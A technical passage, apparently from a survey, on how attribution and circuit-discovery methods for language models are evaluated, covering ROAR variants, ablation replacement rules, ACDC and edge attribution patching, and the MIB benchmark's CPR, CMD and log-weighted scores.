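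The main objection is that a retrained network differs from the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably also informative to the original model. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because the new network can learn to rely on other parts of the image. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas attribution methods are meant to find the pixels that a particular model uses.

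A test on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. They generated 16 features, four of which carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR, since removing uninformative features should do no harm. But all 16 features share a common noise term, and the least-squares model they fitted would generally use the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise, so removing them does damage that model. ROAR's result is correct about the data, and the result without retraining is defensible as a description of the model.

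Redundancy causes a separate problem. Suppose a ranking puts "superb" first in the film review from the previous section. When that word is removed, a retrained model can learn the sentiment from "wonderful", so accuracy doesn't drop and the ranking looks worthless. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the ranking after every round. It masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, ranks the remaining tokens with the new model, masks the next 10% and so on. Once "superb" is masked, the new model depends on "wonderful", so a faithful method will rank that word first in the next round.

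They summarise the curve as a share of the largest possible effect:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every token masked).

A method no better than random scores 0. Across eight text datasets and two types of model, no method was consistently best. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for an older recurrent network and 56.7% for RoBERTa, a transformer. Accuracy often fell most within the first 10% or 20% of tokens, which Madsen and colleagues take as a sign that the methods rank the top tokens well and the rest poorly.

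That is encouraging for short explanations, but only the first round tests a prefix of the original ordering. From the second round onward, the masked tokens come from the rankings of several models. The main objection to ROAR also applies to Recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues say that it evaluates an architecture and not a specific trained model.

When a model is retrained on masked inputs, the choice of masked tokens can also leak the correct label, because the rankings explain that label. A good method masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones, so the retrained model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly on one dataset when 60% of the tokens were masked, and argue that such leaks can only make a method look worse than it is.

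### Better fillers and models that expect gaps

Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trace some of the conflict between rankings to leaks of this kind, in which the outline of the removed region reveals information that the missing pixels no longer carry. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. The original model can be tested without retraining, so ROAD needs far less computation than ROAR. The two removal orders also produce more consistent rankings of the methods.

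*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, so a method's score depends partly on how smooth its maps are. One plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels can restore an isolated missing pixel almost perfectly, but not the middle of a large missing region. A method that marks scattered pixels would then seem to have found nothing important, even if the model relied on those pixels.

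Another remedy is to train or fine-tune the model on inputs with random parts blanked out, then compute the attributions and run the test on that same model. Because the gaps are random, their positions carry no information about the label. One round of training is also enough for every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires training new networks for each method and each level of removal.

Blücher and colleagues' comparison of two ResNet-50 networks suggests that this can work. The networks have the same architecture, but one was trained on much more heavily altered images. That network still recognised the right class with confidence when average-coloured patches covered much of the photograph, while the standard one did not. A milder form of the objection to ROAR applies here. The explanation and the test now concern the same model, but that model has been changed to suit the test. The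 results apply to a deployed system only if it had this extra training, which is expensive for a large model.

### Rules for internal parts

For circuits, the replacement values are activations instead of colours. With the sentence about Mary and John, the common rules test different things:

| Rule | Value for each part outside the circuit | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Can the circuit produce the name with nothing from the other parts? |
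| Noise | Its activation after random noise has garbled the input | Can the circuit cope with disrupted signals from the other parts? |
| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts | Given what these prompts have in common, can the circuit choose the right name? |
| Resampling | Its activation on another prompt | Can the circuit prevail over signals from a different sentence? |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched prompt with only the key details changed | Can the circuit carry those details by itself? |
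| Optimal | The constant that preserves the model's output best | How well could the circuit do if the other parts knew nothing about this sentence? |

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, and setting many of them to zero takes a model far from its normal activations. Means and resampled values stay closer to normal. They also preserve whatever is constant across the prompts, such as the information that the next word should be a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of replacement value partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that make the model output a name should use zeros, and one who wants only the components that determine which name should use means. In the comments on a companion LessWrong post, a reader objected that means over ordinary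 web text would behave much like zeros, and the point was conceded in a reply. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts used to compute the means.

Counterfactual prompts keep spoofing low, and the MIB benchmark relies on them. Li and Janson note that someone must design a suitable counterfactual for every prompt, which is easy for sentences with two names but hard for more general behaviour. The two prompts are identical apart from the changed tokens, so the replaced components may still pass on useful information about the original prompt.

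Optimal ablation, their own proposal, needs no partner prompts. It replaces a component A with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with A set to a, full model),

where L measures the distance between the two outputs and the average runs over the task's prompts. In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No rule that ignores the current input can have a lower loss. Such a rule draws its replacement value from some distribution, so its loss is an average of the losses of individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the best of them.

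Li and Janson measured the loss from removing single attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zeros. They argue that any loss above the optimal value is spoofing, which would mean that most of the loss under the older rules is unrelated to the component's importance. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual values, 62% lower than under means and 88% lower than under resampling.

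However, because gradient descent fits the constants to the task's prompts, they can encode anything those prompts share. If every prompt in a test had the answer "Mary", the constants alone could produce it, and an empty circuit would look perfect. The best constants also depend on which components remain, so a performance curve needs a new fit for every prefix length. Li and Janson found it impractical to fit new constants for every candidate circuit during a step-by-step search.

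### One published circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. To get the published figure of 87%, Wang and colleagues replaced the attention heads outside the circuit with their means, and treated each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. But they described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, and replacing whole heads keeps every connection between the remaining heads, including connections outside the circuit.

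When Miller and colleagues replaced the individual connections instead, the average score rose to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit preferred the right name much more strongly than the full model does. Other changes moved the score too:

- Resampling gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Replacing activations at every token position, not just those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the score.
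- Averaging over more prompts to obtain the means raised it. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average of only a few prompts still points towards particular wrong names.

Scores on single prompts varied even more, and a few were above 10,000%. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing connections when a circuit consists of connections, but they see no general reason to prefer either means or resampling over the other.

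The language model Pythia 2.8B can tell which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing all its activations with their means reduces its accuracy to about a third, the same as guessing. Resampling them from a prompt about an athlete in another sport reduces it to 0%, because the new activations supply a wrong answer. A circuit for this task also scored 0% under resampling. A short prefix leaves nearly all of the signal for that wrong answer in place, so it will tend to look weaker under resampling than under means.

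Even when a model's algorithm is known, the correct circuit depends on what replaces the components that are left out. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights were set to compute the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with zeros removes this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit under that rule. Resampling replaces the value with an identical one, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods using resampling, compared the results with the circuit required under zeros, and concluded that the methods performed poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same rule for the search and the reference circuit, and replaced connections throughout, all three methods found the circuit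 perfectly.

The replacement rule also affects how good hand-made circuits look. Li and Janson found that when the left-out components were replaced with means, resampled values or counterfactual values, automated search produced circuits with fewer connections than Wang and colleagues' circuit and a loss 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. They took the smaller gap as support for optimal ablation because they assumed that careful manual work had found the parts that matter.

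Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined the same question in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a fast search method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. On a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt, using means as replacements gave a circuit of 28 connections, and using counterfactual values gave one of 16. Their overlap, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.571, or 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. The two circuits disagreed with the full model's answers about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. On verb agreement, the circuits had 24 and 25 connections and were again nested.

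The two-name task gave a less reassuring result. Taking the means at each token position, instead of once over all positions, changed the circuit from seven connections to six, only two of which were in the original. Neither circuit was good, since they disagreed with the full model on 72% and 82% of prompts.

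## Faithfulness curves for circuits

Even with a fixed replacement rule, researchers must still decide how large a circuit should be. Early circuit researchers chose one size by hand and scored only that circuit. Newer benchmarks score a discovery method at many sizes and summarize the results as an area computed from the faithfulness curve, as RISE does for pixels.

### One circuit, scored once

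Wang and colleagues call the task with Mary and John indirect object identification. They began with the heads that directly change the logit difference, looked for the heads that influence those, and continued back towards the input. The 26 heads they found work in three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to later heads, which then attend less to "John".
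3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains eight backup name movers, which take over when researchers knock out the regular ones. Two negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

The 87% they report for this circuit measures only faithfulness, and a circuit padded with irrelevant heads could score just as well. Their minimality test therefore checks that every head v contributes something. For each head they look for a set K of other heads in the circuit C that makes this difference large:

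|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|,

where F is again the average logit difference. The set K is necessary because of heads like the backups. Removing a backup alone may change little while the regular name movers work, so its contribution appears only once K has removed them. Every head passed, with a difference of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. The test is lenient, since the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

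Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with about half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. They still preferred the larger circuit, despite its lower faithfulness, because the simpler one did worse when they knocked out parts to test completeness.

### Sweeping a threshold

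Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge is a connection that carries one node's output to a later node, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

1. Start with every edge in place and visit the nodes from the output back to the input.
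2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, which does not call for the behaviour.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now lie from the full model's, using the KL divergence (0 for identical probabilities, larger for more different ones).
4. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

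A higher τ removes more edges. GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On these prompts, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

To compare ACDC with other methods, Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and recorded the share of hand-found edges and the share of other edges that each resulting circuit included. Plotting one share against the other gives an ROC curve, and a larger area under it means the method separates the two kinds of edge better. ACDC had the largest area for indirect object identification and for the task with years. However, Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits, such as the 1,041-edge one for indirect object identification, probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones.

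The sweep also showed how much ACDC's results can depend on τ. ACDC never recovered the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when it used the KL divergence. A researcher who ran ACDC once, at a moderate threshold, would have concluded that the model has no components that work against the right answer.

A single threshold is therefore a poor basis for comparing discovery methods. Suppose method A reaches a faithfulness of 0.6 with 100 edges and 0.9 with 1,000, while method B reaches 0.4 and 0.95 at the same sizes. The better method depends on the size of the circuit. The settings that control size also have no common unit, because ACDC uses a change in KL divergence and other methods use a penalty on a learned mask or a number of heads. Comparing methods at their usual settings may therefore mean comparing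 a circuit of 100 edges with one of 1,000.

Choosing the threshold also involves judgement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of the Pythia language models, describes a sweep over eleven thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001. An automatic filter keeps circuits that retain at least 80% of the model's accuracy, have a KL divergence below 0.5 and fall within an expected size range. A human reviewer then selects one threshold per model. This procedure is reasonable for finding a circuit to study, but a comparison of methods that used it would partly measure the reviewer's choices.

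Conmy and colleagues plotted KL divergence against the number of edges in a test without a reference circuit, which is closer to the current approach. ACDC had a slight advantage above 20 edges. However, each removal in ACDC depends on the edges already removed, so its smaller circuits may not be subsets of its larger ones, and a sweep over thresholds produces a collection of circuits rather than an ordering of edges.

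### From edge scores to circuits

Ordering the edges requires a score for each one. The direct way to compute these scores is edge activation patching, which replaces one edge's value with its value on a counterfactual prompt and records the change in performance. This takes a separate run of the model for each edge, which becomes impractical for large models.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these changes from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the slope of the output with respect to every internal value. For an edge from node u to node v,

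EAP score = (a_u − a′_u) × (slope of m with respect to the input of v).

Here a_u is the output of u on the original prompt, a′_u is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and m is the performance measure. These outputs are lists of numbers, so the product is a sum over their entries. A positive score means the edge helps with the task, and a negative score means it hurts.

The estimate is inaccurate when the slope at the original prompt differs from the average slope between the edge's original and counterfactual values. Suppose an edge's value is 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and that m rises by 1 for each unit increase in that value up to 2.5, then stays flat. Replacing 5 with 0 lowers m by 2.5, but the slope at 5 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

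EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. At the five points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The score is then 5 × 0.4 = 2, much closer to 2.5. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two prompts' input embeddings (the numbers that represent their tokens), and the model computes the rest. Another, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations separately in each layer and needs more runs.

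*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG-inputs, compares each method's top 1 to 200 edges with circuits found by hand. On the task with years, EAP-IG recovered both nodes and edges more accurately than EAP. On indirect object identification, the two methods did about equally well on edges.

The simplest way to build a circuit of n edges is to take the n highest scores, which gives a prefix of the ranking. Such a prefix may contain no path from input to output. A greedy builder avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. An invented model with two heads, A and B, shows the difference:

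| Edge | Score | Place in the ranking | Place in the greedy build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| B to output | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Input to B | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| A to output | 0.1 | 4 | 3 |

The top two edges in the ranking don't connect. A receives the prompt but cannot pass anything on, and B reaches the output but receives only replacement values. If those values come from a counterfactual prompt, the faithfulness of this pair is exactly 0. The greedy builder's first two edges form a complete path through B. This circuit omits the top-ranked edge, so it is not a prefix of the ranking.

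A faithfulness curve for greedily built circuits therefore tests the scores and the builder together. Some methods need a builder. Information flow routes, for example, score an edge by how similar one node's output is to the next node's input, then rescale the scores so that those of the edges entering each node add up to 1. Scores at different nodes are then not comparable, so sorting them all into one list makes little sense.

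### MIB and its two areas

Mueller and colleagues built the circuit part of their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) around curves. It covers four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenge version

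The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small by current standards. The results cover eleven model-task pairs in which the model performs well enough for a circuit to be worth finding. Miller and colleagues had shown that scores depend strongly on the replacement values, so the benchmark fixes a counterfactual for every prompt. In one prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership, Nick then offers someone a nail, and the model must supply that person's name. The counterfactual changes the second "Nick" to "Bob".

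Each method produces circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. In GPT-2 small, the smallest circuit has about 32 edges. If a circuit includes a whole node, all the edges leaving that node count towards its size, or half of them if it includes only half of the node's values. A single node can therefore take up much of a small circuit's edge limit.

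Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals, and they define a score for each. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1,

CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|, for k from 0 to 1.

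In practice, straight lines join the values at the ten sizes. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. CPR favours edges that improve performance on the task, while CMD favours circuits that perform as well as the full model and no better. A circuit that scores well on CMD must therefore also include the parts that worsen the model's performance.

The benchmark therefore ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which puts harmful edges last, and by the absolute values of those scores for CMD, which puts every influential edge near the top. For example, edges with scores of 3, −2 and 1 are ranked 3, 1, −2 for CPR and 3, −2, 1 for CMD.

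The following invented values show how the two areas can disagree:

| Share of edges kept | f, signed order | f, absolute order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each interval contributes its width times the average of its two end values. For the signed order,

CPR = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.27,

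CMD = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.37.

The same calculation gives the absolute order a CPR of 0.89 and a CMD of 0.11. The signed order is better on CPR, and the absolute order is better on CMD.

The disagreement comes entirely from overshoot, where f exceeds 1. Without overshoot, CMD equals 1 − CPR, as in the absolute order. In the signed order, the model does better without its harmful edges, so f rises above 1 and returns to 1 only when those edges are added back. This overshoot raises both CPR and CMD, but in CMD it counts as error.

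Neither CPR nor CMD shows which order is better at a particular size. With 10% of the edges, the signed order matches the full model and the absolute order recovers only 60% of the behaviour, but the absolute order has the better CMD because of the results at larger sizes. About half of the signed order's CPR comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, which is one reason researchers have objected to how CPR weights different sizes.

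### What the baselines scored

The first two columns of scores below are averages of Mueller and colleagues' public test results over the eleven combinations. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve for recovering the edges of a known circuit, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The circuit performs indirect object identification, and Mueller and colleagues trained a separate small transformer to contain it.

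| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) | Recovery of a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

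EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both areas. Its lead over plain EAP is large on CPR but negligible on CMD, where several methods score 0.01 on the same task, which leaves little room for improvement. Node-level circuits do poorly on CMD, probably because including a node also includes many edges.

The benchmark sorts the edges differently for each of the two areas, so a method's two areas describe different circuits. On indirect object identification with Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The CPR means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits chosen by signed value scored more than three times as high as the full model on the faithfulness scale. The CMD means that the circuits chosen by absolute value stayed very close to the full model. A reader who sees both numbers in one row could easily assume they came from the same ordering.

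Exact edge patching can do worse than an approximation of it. On indirect object identification, it does well in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen2.5, however, its CMD on the same task is 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they ran it on too few prompts, as it is so slow. They also note that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

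The methods rank differently when scored on how well they recover the known circuit. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method on both areas, recovers it no better than information flow routes, one of the worst. Using averages instead of counterfactual values to compute the EAP scores worsens average CMD in the main benchmark from 0.08 to 0.19 but slightly improves recovery of the known circuit, from 0.73 to 0.78. The benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values, so methods that use the same values to find circuits have an advantage. The model with the known circuit has only six layers of four heads and may be unrepresentative. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good area as proof that a method has found the right edges.

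### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit methods.

Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid method averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG-inputs scores. It reached a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen2.5 on indirect object identification. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on the same task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen2.5.

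In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the third team (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) kept the EAP-IG scores and proposed three changes to the method for selecting edges from them. Four team members had also helped create the benchmark.

Bootstrapping removes edges whose scores have unreliable signs. The team scored every edge on ten new samples of the training prompts, drawn with repeats allowed. In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. The team kept an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its average score lay clearly on one side of zero. Their formula divides the spread between samples by √10, which makes the interval about three times narrower than a standard bootstrap interval and the filter less strict than "95%" suggests.

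**The positive-negative ratio** is a compromise between ranking edges by signed score and ranking them by absolute score. With a ratio of 0.6 and a limit of ten edges, the circuit first takes the six edges with the highest positive scores, then the four remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. The ratio was introduced because ranking by absolute score alone can admit too many harmful edges and make the circuit less faithful. The best ratio differed between models and tasks, so it was tuned on validation data for each model-task pair.

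**Integer linear programming** replaces the greedy builder with a solver that looks for the connected circuit with the highest total score within the size limit. It solves each size separately, so a larger circuit may not contain the smaller one.

The team used the solver with the positive-negative ratio for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. On the public test sets, each combination beat the greedy baseline in four cases out of six:

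| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen2.5, indirect object | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 2, indirect object | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma 2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
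| Gemma 2, ARC easy | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

These gains are tiny except for the CPR for Qwen2.5 on indirect object identification, which rose by 11%. On the validation data, bootstrapping alone raised CPR in all six cases, while the solver alone lowered it in four. But bootstrapping could make CMD much worse, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen2.5 on indirect object identification.

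The greedy baselines in this table differ from the scores that Mueller and colleagues published for EAP-IG-inputs. For Gemma 2 on indirect object identification, the CPR is 5.62 in this table, but Mueller and colleagues reported 3.20. The difference may come from how the circuits were built. Nikankin and colleagues describe the benchmark's standard procedure as greedy, but Mueller and colleagues state that they took the top edges directly for every method except information flow routes. Until someone resolves this, comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers.

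The official results also need care because Arad and colleagues label their tables as private test results, but the baseline rows match the public test figures of Mueller and colleagues. Against those public figures, the edge-selection entry improves CPR on indirect object identification from 1.85 to 1.89 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.71 in Qwen2.5. Neither score beats Mueller and colleagues' private test figures for the same baseline, which are 1.89 and 1.73. The entry still shows a gain in Llama 3.1, at 2.39 compared with 2.04. The hybrid method also still shows gains in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5, so combining scores is the better-supported idea, although the team tested it on only three combinations.

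### Scores that allow for interactions

Nikankin and colleagues found that their solver's circuits had much higher total scores than the greedy builder's but were not much more faithful. They conclude that the edge scores are inaccurate. One likely cause is that scoring each edge separately misses the effects of removing several edges together.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies one such effect inside attention heads. A head divides its attention among earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and each receive half of the attention. If an experimenter suppresses one, its share moves to the other and the head's output stays the same. Each token therefore looks unimportant on its own, although suppressing both would change the output.

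GIM changes the backward pass to make up for this. It spreads the attention more evenly before computing slopes, which approximates suppressing several tokens at once. It also corrects for interactions in the step that rescales activations and where the model multiplies two values that depend on the same input. On MIB, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, and did better in all eleven combinations.

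On CMD, GIM performed only about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, but that this advantage is lost when the benchmark sorts edges by absolute value. If so, GIM is better at choosing edges that raise performance, but does not match the model more closely. Matryoshka attribution, which trains the ordering itself, has since been compared with these methods on the same leaderboard.

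## How much weight the first few components get

The area under a performance curve is a weighted average of the measurements along it:

score = w₁f(k₁) + w₂f(k₂) + … + w_n f(k_n),

where f(k) is the performance of the first k components and the weights add up to 1. The weights depend on how the researcher draws the size axis. On a linear axis every extra component counts the same, whether it is the second or the ten-thousandth. On a logarithmic axis every doubling counts the same, so the step from 10 to 20 components counts as much as the step from 10,000 to 20,000.

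### Linear and logarithmic axes

The ten circuit sizes that Mueller and colleagues use, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but CPR and CMD are areas on a linear one. The two axes divide the range very differently:

| Share of edges kept | Share of the linear axis | Share of the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 33% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 33% |
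| 10% to 50% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% to 100% | 50% | 10% |

The range from 0.1% to 100% spans three factors of ten. Sizes up to 1% cover one of them, so they get a third of the weight. The last doubling, from 50% to 100%, gets log₁₀ 2 / 3, or about a tenth.

When straight lines join the measurements, each measurement's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours. For the circuit with 50% of the edges, this is (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. The four smallest circuits together have a weight of 0.014. The measurement at 100% has a weight of 0.25, although every method scores 1 there.

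Arora and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a random ordering gets about 0.25 CPR on a linear axis, because its faithfulness stays near 0 until half the edges are in place and then climbs to 1. Random scores averaged 0.27 CPR in the benchmark, so nearly all of that average can come from this climb. On the logarithmic axis, the same climb would add only 0.05.

A linear axis can hide large differences between small circuits. Suppose one method matches GPT-2 small from 32 edges (0.1%) onward, while another has a faithfulness of 0 below 325 edges (1%) and matches the model from there. The first method needs a tenth as many edges, but the two differ by only 0.0065 in CPR. The second could make up the difference with a faithfulness of 1.02 instead of 1 when its circuit includes half of the edges. On the logarithmic axis, the first method leads by 0.28.

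The effect on a single component is easiest to see when it adds a fixed amount to performance. A component at rank r then contributes to every prefix from r onward, so in a list of N components it earns roughly

linear credit = 1 − r/N,

logarithmic credit = 1 − log r / log N,

as a share of the most it could earn. If a method puts the most important of 1,000 components in 100th place, that component loses 10% of its credit on the linear axis and 67% on the logarithmic one.

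### Compactness and the circuit recognition score

Other fields have long given extra weight to the top of a list, because their users stop early. Few people read the fortieth search result. A laboratory that uses software to rank compounds by likely activity can test only those near the top. Vaidyanathan and colleagues base their circuit recognition score on metrics from both fields. One is discounted cumulative gain, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen described for information retrieval in 2002. Its common form divides the value of the result at rank r by log₂(r + 1), so the third result counts half as much as the first. The others are the "early recognition" metrics for drug screening that Truchon and Bayly discussed in 2007.

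For a curve h measured at sizes ℓ₁ to ℓ_J, the circuit recognition score is

CRS = Σ wⱼ × min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the local spacing of the sizes on a logarithmic scale. At the benchmark's ten sizes, each weight comes to between 9% and 11% of the total. The score is therefore close to a plain average of the ten measurements, with anything above 1 counted as 1. There is no matching limit at the bottom, so negative values count in full.

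Compactness, which Arora and colleagues introduced, also uses a logarithmic axis but replaces faithfulness with accuracy. For each circuit size, they calculate

IIA(k) = share of prompts on which the original prompt's answer has a higher logit than the counterfactual prompt's answer.

IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy. Compactness is the area under this curve, divided by the length of the axis:

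compactness = Σ (log kᵢ₊₁ − log kᵢ) × (IIA(kᵢ) + IIA(kᵢ₊₁)) / 2, divided by (log k_n − log k₁).

In the three-component model from the first section, the good ordering A, B, C makes the right name lead from the first component onward, so compactness is 1. With C, B, A, the right name leads only once all three components are in place, and compactness is 0.18. The linear areas under the faithfulness curves for these two orderings are 0.7 and 0.3, respectively.

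Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a very strong result at one size can't hide a weak one at another, as it can with the unbounded logit difference. But accuracy ignores partial progress. In the poor ordering, C and B together recover 30% of the behaviour but get no credit because the wrong name still leads by 0.2. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Makelov and colleagues' point that the logit difference registers effects too small to change the answer. The recognition score also reflects partial progress.

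Both scores also need a chosen starting point for the axis, because a logarithmic scale has no zero. Starting at 0.1% of the edges gives circuits with up to 1% of the edges a third of the weight, while starting at 0.01% would give them half.

The choice of axis can also affect which ordering a researcher builds. Arora and colleagues raised the compactness of their trained ordering above that of integrated gradients by training it more often on short prefixes, but this lowered its CPR. Methods that learned a circuit for one fixed size did well on CPR but scored lower on compactness than a basic gradient method.

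### An early curve and an overshooting one

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two faithfulness curves for verb agreement in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. In one, the smallest circuits recover some of the behaviour and larger circuits recover more. In the other, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late, overshooting curve |
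|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

It may seem odd that the late curve also does better on CMD, which counts overshoot as an error. The two linear scores contain the explanation. Let O be the area by which a curve exceeds 1 and U the area by which it falls short. Then

CPR = 1 + O − U,

CMD = O + U.

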